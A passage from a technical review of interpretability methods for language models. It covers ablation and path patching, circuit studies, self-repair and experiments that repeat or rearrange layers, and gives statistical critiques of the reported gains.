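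The decomposition also falls short of its own requirement. After 20 steps of adversarial search, ablating supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the model's predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40, so some combinations of these subcomponents matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect or want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit small amounts of interference from circuits that have almost no effect in normal use. However, they do not know how much robustness is enough.

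Mechanisms that are always active together are another weak point of the method. In the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected it to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that the model uses at every token. The two previous-token subcomponents are close to this case, since both are important on more than 96 percent of tokens.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a more recent form of parameter decomposition and tests it on attention heads with familiar roles. In one head that detects repeated tokens, the method found a component for the name "John" and another that writes "duplicate name", each with a strong causal effect on the other. Removing several components of a previous-token head suppressed its usual attention pattern. Researchers know roughly what these heads do, even if they don't know every step, so the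 heads offer a partial reference for checking the method in a trained model.

Theory is little help in judging how much a model could gain by spreading features across layers. There are mathematical bounds on how many superposed features a decoder can recover from a vector of a given width, but they apply to one place in the model at a time. To extend them to several layers, one would first have to define a joint representation. Its width could not simply be the sum of the layers' widths, because a vector that persists across layers adds no new information after the first. In September 2026, Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for this setting.

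## Ablating and patching features and the links between layers

A researcher can change one part of a model's computation and see what happens downstream without knowing the model's true circuit. For example, removing layer 3's write in the earlier numerical cases gave the same result for persistence, amplification and a multi-step circuit. Finer interventions can distinguish these cases by changing only what one layer receives from another.

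### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

Ablation replaces the output of a component, such as an attention head or an MLP, and lets the rest of the model run. The replacement can be zeros, the component's average output over many texts, or its output on another text (resample ablation). Zeros gave noisy results in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), perhaps because later layers rely on a component's average output as a constant offset.

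Activation patching usually inserts part of a successful run into an unsuccessful one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with its stored clean value.

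If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the patched activation matters for the task. The usual score is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

where LD is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The result is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean behaviour.

Both methods affect everything downstream of the component. Path patching affects only what chosen later components receive from it. The difference is easiest to see in the earlier formula for two consecutive layers, y = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)). The first layer's update f(x) appears twice, once as a lasting term and once as part of the second layer's input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, separate the two by giving every path its own copy of the input:

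y = x₀ + f(x₁) + g(x₂ + f(x₃))

Ablating the earlier layer changes both x₁ and x₃, while blocking the link between the layers changes only x₃. If the replacement is zero, ablation gives x + g(x) and blocking the link gives x + f(x) + g(x). The second expression is the parallel approximation that Calvo González and colleagues tested in Llama 2, so their experiment amounted to blocking the link between the two layers in each pair for all features at once.

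With three or more components, component A may affect C directly or only through B. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that patching whole components can't distinguish these cases, but path patching can.

### What each explanation predicts

The table below shows the results of four tests on the earlier cases and on the artefact in which layer 3 writes 4 units of an unrelated feature 60 degrees from d. The first three columns of numbers give the reading along d after layer 6, which is 2 in every intact model. Blocking the link makes layer 4 run as if layer 3 had written nothing, but leaves layer 3's write in the stream for everything else.

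For the last column, the researcher starts from a run in which the feature is absent and adds 2 units along d after layer 6. The detector's output is then 2 in every case, so the column instead shows how much of its normal input a later layer receives if it reads the feature the model actually uses.

| Explanation | Without layer 3's write | Without layer 4's write | Link from layer 3 to layer 4 blocked | Feature restored only after layer 6 |
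|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: persistence | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| B: cross-layer superposition | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 100% |
| C: amplification | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D: multi-step circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Artefact | 0 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

Blocking the link from layer 3 to layer 4 shows whether layer 4 was responding to layer 3. In cross-layer superposition, removing what layer 4 writes lowers the reading by 0.5, but blocking the link has no effect, because layer 4 writes its share regardless of what layer 3 does. Under amplification, both interventions lower the reading to 1.

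Restoring the feature after layer 6 is the only test in the table that separates persistence from the artefact. A later layer that reads the unrelated feature receives 1 unit from the restored vector instead of its usual 4. The test gives no information about how the model built the restored feature.

Some pairs remain hard to tell apart. Strong amplification can look like a multi-step circuit. For example, if layer 3 writes 0.1 units along d and layer 4 adds 1.9, blocking the link lowers the reading to 0.1, which is easy to mistake for 0. The earlier example of a companion feature e, which made layers 4 and 5 seem to amplify d, can also be adjusted to match every number in the amplification row. In the adjusted example, layer 3 writes 0.5 units along both d and e, and layers 4 and 5 each double what is present along e and add the same amount along d. Blocking only the part of layer 3's write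 that lies along d still distinguishes this from true amplification, because the reading stays at 2 in the adjusted example but falls to 1 under true amplification.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit whose links researchers have tested this way is in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced what it sent directly to a chosen target with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names.

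They found a chain of three main steps. Early heads detect that "John" has appeared twice. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer first, counting from 0) pass this on to the "name movers", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend less to "John" and copy "Mary" to the output. The early heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Altering this position signal in their output had at least 88 percent of the effect of patching the four middle heads, while changing the name but not its position had less than 8 percent.

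Blocking particular links damages the answer in the way the chain predicts, which is strong evidence for a multi-step circuit. Part of the circuit also resembles cross-layer superposition. The four middle heads are in layers 7 and 8, and each affects the name movers along paths that pass through no other head. Both layers therefore contribute to the signal, though the heads in layer 8 may also respond to those in layer 7.

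The full circuit has 26 heads and kept 87 percent of the model's logit difference of 3.56 when all other heads were ablated. But a search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in logit difference, so the circuit description must be missing something important.

Even the standard induction circuit turned out to have more links than expected. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a two-layer model and kept only the paths the standard account requires, replacing everything else the induction heads received. The account scored 28 percent, on a scale where 0 percent means it does no better than ignoring the induction heads. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current token, and restricting how far back the previous-token head could look, raised the score to 49 percent.

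### Channels between heads

Path patching shows that one head affects another but not which part of its output does so. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for that part in the weights. Elhage and colleagues had proposed measuring how strongly two heads are connected with

score = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

where W₁ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and W₂ is one through which the later head reads. In GPT-2 small, this score was little help, since heads known to interact often scored no higher than random ones.

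Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, which made the connections stand out. One piece of head 8.6 had a score with name mover 9.9 five standard deviations above the average piece. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, passes its signal to the later inhibiting heads mainly through two pieces. The signal has to persist through the layers in between, so this link combines persistence with a multi-step circuit.

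The researchers tested the channels by deleting one piece at a time and measuring how much more the name mover attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. Deleting the highest-scoring piece of an inhibiting head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14 percent, although deleting the one in head 7.3 had little effect. Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a vector along its channel gave finer control. Moving the vector one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the name mover avoid the second, whatever the names were.

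Such narrow channels help researchers distinguish between explanations, because blocking one direction leaves the rest of a head's output intact. But they may not be universal, since the same method revealed no comparable channel between previous-token heads and induction heads.

### Two-hop factual recall

In larger models, researchers have studied the order of steps most closely in two-hop recall. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first recall John Lennon, the "bridge", and then Yoko Ono. If the bridge appears only after the layers that hold facts about Lennon's marriage, those layers can't use it.

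Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six models, up to LLaMA 3 70B in size, after removing questions the models could answer by a shortcut. They copied the vector at the end of "Imagine" into another prompt, which makes the model describe the entity the vector represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, this first revealed the bridge at layer 7.7 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the last token of the question at layer 16.9. In the 80-layer LLaMA 3 70B, the averages were closer together, at 27.1 and 30.7. These averages cover only successful decodings, and the bridge was decodable in 49 percent of correctly answered questions for the 13B model and 63 percent for the 70B model.

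Biran and colleagues tested the link by stopping the last token, in windows of seven layers, from attending to the end of the first hop. They detected information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered questions, but they counted a question if this test or either of two decoding methods detected it. The percentages therefore don't show how often the link was necessary.

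They also studied failures in which the model could produce each fact separately. They took the vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and continued the run, so that the layers in between processed it again. For 32 to 66 percent of failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. We would expect this if the model had computed the bridge too late. But a 32-layer model offers up to 496 pairs of layers, so some of the successes may be due to chance.

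Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured more directly when the second hop uses the bridge. Shi replaced the vector at the bridge position in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B. The replacement was the model's own representation of the correct entity, taken from the sentence "This is about" followed by the entity's name. Replacing the vector at a single layer between 2 and 10 in Qwen2.5, or between 6 and 12 in Qwen3, raised accuracy from 0.03–0.06 to 0.20–0.26. Naming the entity in the question gave 0.22–0.34. Replacement at late layers failed.

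Shi then blocked all attention to the bridge from a given layer onwards. Qwen2.5 kept at least 90 percent of its correct answers when the block began at layer 24. The second hop therefore starts to read the bridge by the middle layers and has mostly finished by layer 24. These experiments locate the ends of the span, but they don't show that every layer within it reads the bridge. They do suggest that the bridge information persists across layers, since one replacement at an early layer was enough for the later layers.

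The same method explains why fine-tuned models often cannot use the new facts they learn. A model taught that someone is now a citizen of Japan can repeat this, but when asked for the head of state of that person's country, it may still name the old country's head of state. On 213 such questions, replacing only the bridge vector with the model's representation of the new entity raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 0.21–0.28 to 0.54–0.55. Using the representation of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20. The second step evidently still worked but received the wrong input.

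*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) changed one intermediate entity in text models and kept the others fixed to measure each hop's effect. Changing the intermediate concept can also redirect answers about images. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a vision-language model that saw a Canadian flag and answered "Ottawa, Ontario". Altering the components related to the country changed the answer to "Athens, Attica". However, switching Denmark to Jamaica changed an airport code from CPH to SIN instead of Jamaica's KIN. Altering the capital as well worked better, so the answer may not depend on the country feature alone.

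A multi-step task doesn't necessarily use every layer in its span equally. On 100 two-hop questions, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) found high attribution scores in three bands of layers in GPT-2 Large: MLPs in layers 0 to 10, MLPs around layers 17 to 22, and both heads and MLPs in layers 29 to 35.

Models may not always work hop by hop on longer chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded entities from Llama 3 8B on four-hop questions that it answered correctly. On average, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity did at the subject, at layer 5.6. They found no such inversion on two-hop questions.

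Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. An early trace of the answer could also be a guess based on association, and its presence doesn't show that the model relies on it. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume a four-hop question uses four successive groups of layers.

### Self-repair

Ablation is harder to interpret when later layers compensate for the ablated part. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. In one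 example, ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 increased the contribution of the attention sublayer of layer 20.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing a head's direct effect, which is what its output itself adds to the score of the correct token, with the total change after ablation:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

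If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Layer normalisation may have accounted for 30 percent of the self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling enlarges what remains. Some MLP neurons that normally oppose a head also stopped doing so when the head was ablated.

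Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such standing opposition explains self-repair more generally. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. Instead of just removing the main signal, they varied its strength λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (neutral) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). They then measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict, and fitted

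E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the unit weakens the signal in the intact model, and it does so less after ablation because there is less signal to weaken. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat until the signal fell below some level. Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative for 52 and positive for 16. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

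The evidence for a standing response is good, at least in this task. The proportion of opposing units may not generalise, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Renormalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda estimated.

Self-repair can make persistence look like cross-layer superposition. Suppose layer 3 writes 2 units along d and layer 5 writes 1.5 − 0.75r, where r is the reading it receives. In the intact model, layer 5 writes 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the final reading is 2. Without layer 3's write, layer 5 writes 1.5, so the final reading is 1.5, the same as in case B. Blocking the link from layer 3 to layer 5 distinguishes the two cases. Layer 5 again writes 1.5, but layer 3's 2 units are still in the stream, so the final reading rises to 3.5, whereas in case B it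 would stay at 2.

Compensation also means that a circuit found in the intact model can be incomplete. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a method that removes the main circuit and then looks for components that have become important. This can find backups that ordinary ablation misses, but these backups may do little in normal use.

### When the next layer erases the feature

A feature's span can end because a later layer removes it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, which reported the opposing updates of adjacent layers described earlier, also tested whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one. The experiment multiplied the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input by factors from 0 to 2. As the factor increased, the later layer's output opposed that contribution more strongly, and the relationship was nearly linear. At a factor of 0, which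 blocks the link, some later layers instead wrote in the same direction as the earlier layer, compensating for the missing contribution as in self-repair.

The next layer opposed only some parts of an update. To see which parts it changes, the researchers computed how a small change in the layer's input affects its output, and found directions along which the output changes by λ times the change in input. Since the output is added to the input, a vector of 2 units along such a direction becomes 2(1 + λ) units. It disappears if λ is −1 and grows to 3 units if λ is 0.5.

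Where adjacent layers in Llama 3.1 8B opposed each other, the values of λ for the 50 directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly clustered around −1 and 0.5. The next layer therefore seems to erase what it receives along some of these directions and amplify it along others. This is more direct evidence of amplification than the similarity between updates and the residual stream, because λ measures a layer's response to its input. However, the 50 directions account for just over 15 percent of the earlier update's variance, and nobody has shown that they correspond to interpretable features.

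The pattern appeared in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. In OLMo 7B it was absent 5 percent of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21 percent. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, a dictionary trained at one layer will include features that the next layer removes.

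Some measures can hide components that oppose the correct answer. In GPT-2 small, two heads lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping names, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.03. Patching in an opposing head could therefore lower it by at most another 0.03. They found only one of the two heads using probability, but found both using the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

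### Windows that make a mechanism look wider

Causal tracing, which Meng and others used in 2022 to develop the fact-editing method ROME, is a form of activation patching. It adds random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restores clean activations. To locate factual recall in MLPs, Meng and others restored several adjacent layers at once. Their plots showed a broad peak in the early-middle layers.

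The window itself widens such a peak. If only layer 15 matters and the window covers ten layers, ten consecutive windows contain layer 15, so the plot shows an effect ten layers wide. More generally, a window of w layers overlaps a mechanism that spans s layers at s + w − 1 positions.

Zhang and Nanda found that windows also make the peak higher. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the MLP outputs of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. The peak from single layers was fairly weak. The peak around layer 16 was clear under random noise but much less visible when they replaced the subject with another real one. They suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike any it saw in training.

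They suggest two reasons for the extra effect of a window. Several layers may jointly do something that none can do alone, or the window may keep corrupted information from spreading through the layers it covers. The first reason would fit cross-layer superposition. For example, if four layers each write 0.5 units and a later layer responds only above 1.5, the later layer will respond when all four are restored but not when only one is.

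Simple amplification predicts the opposite. In case C, restoring only layer 3's write gives a final reading of 2, because layers 4 and 5 amplify it. Restoring only layer 4's write or only layer 5's gives 1. These separate effects add up to 4, but restoring all three writes together gives only 2. The GPT-2 XL results therefore count against simple amplification as the whole explanation. They don't establish joint writing, though, because preventing corruption from spreading could have the same effect.

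More recent work uses windows more cautiously. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) describes patching windows of two and four layers in models that read bar charts. It treats a larger effect as accumulated recovery and doesn't assume that each layer in the window does the same thing. Comparing several window widths also helps to estimate how many layers a mechanism actually spans. If windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers produce effects 5, 7 and 12 layers wide, the formula above gives a mechanism of three layers each time.

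## Repeating, skipping and swapping blocks of layers

Ablation and patching change what a component writes or receives. A researcher can also leave the components alone and change the order in which the layers run. Every layer takes a residual-stream vector and returns one of the same length, so any layer can take another layer's output as its input. In a six-layer model, repeating the block of layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 6. Skipping the block gives 1, 2, 5, 6, which is the same as zero ablation of both layers. Swapping the two layers gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6. None of these changes requires retraining, and repeating a block adds computing time but no new weights.

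The table gives the final reading along d after such changes to the four numerical cases from the start of the report, assuming that each layer follows the same rule whenever it runs.

| Explanation | Normal order | Layers 3 to 6 repeated | Only layer 4 repeated | Layers 3 and 4 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: persistence | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B: cross-layer superposition | 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| C: amplification | 2 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
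| D: multi-step circuit | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Swapping layers shows whether their order matters. It makes no difference in cases A and B, but in case D, layer 4 runs before it has anything to convert. Repeating the whole block makes amplification easier to see, because the second pass starts with 2 units instead of none.

The experiments with real models are much less informative because they mostly count correct answers on a benchmark. A higher score shows that the new order of layers helped with those questions, but not which features changed.

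### Seven layers of Qwen2-72B

In mid-2024 a hobbyist, David Noel Ng, took first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where thousands of models competed on six benchmarks. The winning entry was Qwen2-72B with a block of seven middle layers repeated and no weights changed (Ng, 2026, *LLM Neuroanatomy*).

Ng, posting as dnhkng (2026), summarised the findings on Hacker News in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*. Repeating one layer or a slightly longer block did nothing, and repeating a block that was too long made the model worse. Ng concluded that training forms separate circuits in the stack of layers, and that these circuits work only when kept whole.

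On this view, the first and last layers translate between tokens and an internal form of "thought", and a model needs only one copy of these layers. Ng points out that models can hold a conversation in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, though they cannot have seen many such conversations in training. Ng finds it more plausible that the model translates Base64 into its usual internal form than that it has a second set of reasoning circuits for it. In two later posts, Ng takes up the idea that the middle layers work in a form that does not depend on the language of the text.

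A common internal form would help explain why a model still produces sensible text when its middle layers run twice. It would not explain why the score goes up, or why repeating seven layers works when repeating one does not.

Others have tried the method on different models. xlayn's *LLM Circuit Finder* reports a 17 percent improvement in reasoning from repeating three layers of Qwen2.5-32B. It also reports that repeating layers 12 to 14 of Devstral-24B raised the score on 50 logical deduction questions from 0.22 to 0.76. Austin's Nerdy Things' *One Layer, +12%* tested 667 configurations of small models and found a gain from repeating a single layer. That conflicts with Ng's claim that repeating a single layer does nothing, unless the gain arose by chance from testing so many configurations.

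### CircuitProbe's predictions

Finding a good block by trial and error takes hours of computing, so *CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) tries to predict which blocks are good from activations. The method runs 10 to 50 short texts through the model and records, at each layer, the update's size, the cosine similarity between the residual stream before and after the update, the norm's growth, the variance between texts and the number of dimensions the updates use. It then ranks candidate blocks by two scores. The stability score is higher for blocks where the update's size has stopped changing from one layer to the next, especially just after a stretch of large changes. The anomaly score is higher for blocks with unusually large and varied updates.

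In all nine models Panuganti tested, the block predicted from the first score was in roughly the first third of the network, and the block predicted from the second was near the end. Panuganti calls the early blocks "stability circuits" and the late ones "magnitude circuits". The predictions hardly changed with the texts or their language, and Panuganti concludes that reasoning circuits are fixed during pretraining.

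In eight of the nine models, the predicted magnitude circuit is the last three layers, which may have a simpler explanation. The last layers make large updates whatever the text is about, so a score that increases with update size will select them whether or not they form a circuit. The predictions for early blocks also vary within the study. For Qwen2.5-7B, Panuganti lists layers 6 to 10 as the top prediction but gives it as layers 3 to 5 in the validation experiment.

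The more useful evidence comes from repeating the blocks and testing the models on 250 questions about mathematics, causes, logical order and dates.

| Model | Normal | Block repeated | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |
| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
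| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |

Panuganti infers that repetition consistently helps models of up to 3 billion parameters and harms larger ones, but only TinyLlama's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. One Qwen model gained a single correct answer out of 250, which is no evidence of help, and the changes for the other three Qwen models are also within the range of chance. TinyLlama's best block ranked fourth among the predictions, so its result also involved some searching.

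### The best of 820 blocks

The first and last layers determine a block, so a model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 possible blocks. A 40-layer model has 820, and the 80-layer Qwen2-72B has 3,240. If a researcher tries many blocks and reports the best score, part of that score is due to luck.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. A score p on n questions has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

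The standard error of a score of 0.22 on 50 questions is √(0.22 × 0.78/50), or 0.059. The highest of 820 independent scores lies on average about 3.2 standard errors above their mean. Even if no block had any effect on the model's ability, the best one would therefore score about 0.22 + 3.2 × 0.059 = 0.41 by chance, nearly double the mean.

This calculation treats the 820 scores as independent, but overlapping blocks share layers, and all blocks are tested on the same questions. Chance also affects a block's score less when repeating the block changes fewer answers. If repetition changes 10 of the 50 answers, each equally likely to go from wrong to right or the reverse, the number of correct answers typically moves by √10, or about 3. If it changes only four, the number typically moves by 2.

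Devstral's gain is much too large for this explanation. Its score of 0.76 is nine standard errors above 0.22. If the true rate stayed at 0.22 whichever block was repeated, the chance that the model would get 38 or more of the 50 questions right with any of the 820 blocks would be less than one in a trillion. Repeating layers 12 to 14 therefore changed the model's performance on these questions, but this doesn't establish whether it improved the model's reasoning.

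Mistral's gain is less certain. Panuganti reports that repeating layers 2 to 4 raised its score on a small reasoning test from 29.4 to 70.6 percent, the best result among 12 configurations. All the scores on this test are multiples of 1/17, so it apparently had 17 questions, of which the model got 5 right before and 12 after. If repetition had no effect and the model's true rate was 5 in 17, the best of 12 configurations would score this high less than 1 percent of the time. But a rate measured on 17 questions is very uncertain, and if the true rate was 8 in 17, the chance rises to about 40 percent. The same model lost 14 correct answers on the 250-question test. Panuganti suggests that repetition strengthens particular reasoning skills and disrupts others, such as following instructions. That may be so, but showing it would require new questions like the original 17.

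Panuganti uses Phi-4 as a reference because someone had already tested 42 configurations. In that model, the known "reasoning circuit" at layers 6 to 10 improved the reasoning score by 5.88 percentage points, or one question in 17. The block also improved the mathematics score by 7.6 points, but it is a very weak reference for where reasoning happens.

The 12 percent gain from a single layer also needs to be tested on new questions. If a model gets about half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 points, and the best of 667 configurations with no real effect would gain about 16 points by luck.

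Ng's result is less likely to come from picking a block that happened to score well, because Ng chose the block using tests, including arithmetic, that were separate from the leaderboard's benchmarks. The fair comparison is with the unmodified model, because first place among thousands of entries is partly luck.

Picking the highest-scoring block can also make circuits look more sharply bounded than they are. Panuganti reports that moving a block by even one layer removes the gain or makes the model worse, and treats this as evidence of precise boundaries. But the highest of many scores is usually inflated by chance, and the scores of neighbouring blocks are less likely to be, so the neighbours would look worse even if repeating them were just as useful. Retesting the best block and its neighbours on new questions would show how much of the boundary is real.

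### Better reasoning or better-formed answers

Devstral's baseline of 0.22 is also suspicious because it is close to chance. Logical deduction questions with five objects have five answer options, so guessing gives about 0.20. A 24-billion-parameter model that scores this low may well be failing to finish its answer or to write it in a form that the scoring program can read. If so, a repeated block could raise the score greatly without improving the model's reasoning.

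Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, found the same problem in a related method. Li and others had trained a small network, called a router, to choose, for each question, which blocks of up to four layers a model should skip or repeat, and reported that it improved accuracy. When Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment, the router improved accuracy only where the original prompt led the model to give badly formatted answers. One fixed rearrangement, used for every question, did better than the router. With a prompt that kept the format intact, the router's first choice was the normal layer order on all six models.

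They also addressed the selection problem. For each model and difficulty level, they chose one rearrangement using validation questions and tested it on 500 new mathematics questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. The figures for the rearranged versions are averages over three searches.

| Difficulty | Qwen3-8B, normal | Qwen3-8B, rearranged | Qwen3-32B, normal | Qwen3-32B, rearranged |
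|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 48.2 | 48.2 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| 2 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 51.6 | 62.0 |
| 3 | 35.6 | 37.1 | 38.2 | 47.3 |
| 4 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 16.6 | 33.5 |
| 5 (hardest) | 9.4 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.3 |

Qwen3-8B gained nothing overall, and the four models not shown also stayed near their normal scores or fell below them. Qwen3-32B gained a lot because the test cut off answers after 50 tokens and the rearranged model reached its answer sooner.

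The results look much better if the researcher can choose a different rearrangement for each question after seeing the correct answer. With Qwen3-8B, Westerhoff and colleagues found a working order for 88.5 percent of the easiest questions. This figure reflects selection, since almost any disturbance gives the model another try. Random sampling is a fairer comparison because it also gives the model several tries. Averaged over models and difficulties, 43 percent of new questions were solved by at least one of the five best rearrangements, against 37 percent for five random samples. Rearranging layers therefore produces usefully different answers, but its advantage over sampling is modest.

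Most of the successful rearrangements were fragile. Among those with more than one edit, undoing a single edit restored the wrong answer in 45 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. The search kept these rearrangements because they produced the right answer, and many may have only just done so. Their fragility therefore may not show that the edits work together as a unit. Wrong answers close to the correct one were also about 1.5 times as likely to be fixable as unrelated ones. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that rearrangement mostly makes a small adjustment to an answer the model has nearly reached.

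### Where a model tolerates rearrangement

Most of the gains are doubtful, but models clearly tolerate changes in some places much better than in others. Before the experiments with the router, Westerhoff and colleagues repeated and skipped every possible block of layers in Qwen3-8B and scored the modified models on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They also compared the next-token predictions obtained from the embeddings and from each of the 36 layers.

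The two maps had the same boundaries. Predictions changed sharply at layer 6, and repeating or skipping any block that spanned this boundary ruined the model's accuracy. After layer 25, the layers' predictions were similar, and skipping layers did little harm. The best block to repeat was layers 18 to 22.

This suggests a simpler account than Ng's. When a block runs twice, its first layer receives the output of its last layer in place of its normal input. The second pass works normally if the two are similar enough, but if they are very different, as they are across layer 6, the first layer receives a kind of input it never received in training. The boundaries of a usable block would then mark changes in how the model represents text, and the block need not contain a circuit. Neighbouring layers usually look alike, so the map is most informative where similarity drops. Westerhoff and colleagues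 caution that their evidence is a correlation in one model on one benchmark. The account also explains only why repeating a block does no harm, not why it would help.

Experiments by Lad and others, who deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, support the same conclusion. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and accuracy fell most when the first or last layers were changed. Lad and others proposed four stages of inference, in which the model combines tokens into larger units, builds up features of the text, turns these features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction by removing what doesn't fit. If this is right, neighbouring layers in the same stage can be swapped with little loss of accuracy because they do similar work. Cases A and B in the first table fit this pattern. However, a multi-step circuit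 can also survive a swap of two layers if it does not use both of them.

Results differ on which stage is best to repeat. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) searched exhaustively over Qwen3.5 base models and selected an eight-layer block at the start of the network, layers 1 to 8 in the 4-billion-parameter model and layers 0 to 7 in the 9-billion-parameter model. Repeating blocks that began at layers 13 to 20 made these models worse at predicting text. This conflicts with Ng's rule that the early, translating layers should run only once. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since predicting ordinary text and solving puzzles may benefit from repeating different layers.

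The tolerance of late layers also fits the small, gradual updates that Csordás and colleagues found in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B. If later layers do not rely on such an update, skipping the layer that makes it removes only that update.

### Iterative refinement and smaller steps

If many layers make small improvements to the same representation, repeating them might improve it further. This idea is known as iterative refinement. Unlike Ng's explanation, it implies that the exact boundaries of the repeated block should not matter much if every layer in it does the same kind of refining. Repeating one layer several times should then help about as much as repeating several layers once.

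Refinement has to overcome a practical problem, which is that a plain repetition usually makes models worse. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, found this across several families and proposed taking smaller steps instead. Let G(h) be the output of a block for input h. Two plain passes give G(G(h)). The damped version moves only part of the way each time:

h′ = h + (1/K)(G(h) − h)

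With K = 2, the model runs the block twice and takes half of each change. With K = 1, the formula gives the original model.

The four numerical cases show why half-steps should be safer. Repeating layers 3 to 6 in the ordinary way doubles the feature from 2 to 4 units in cases A, B and D, and later layers may respond badly to a strength that did not occur in training. Two half-steps keep the feature at 2. Under amplification, plain repetition gives 10 and two half-steps give 3.5, so damping helps a great deal but does not restore the normal value.

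With this change, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 2.64 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so a score on the full set has a standard error of under half a point, and luck is unlikely to explain the gain even after some searching. The other gains that Chen and colleagues highlight are weaker evidence. For example, Moonlight-16B-A3B-Instruct gained 1.20 points on OpenBookQA, which is six more correct answers on a test set of 500 questions.

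### Models whose training involves repetition

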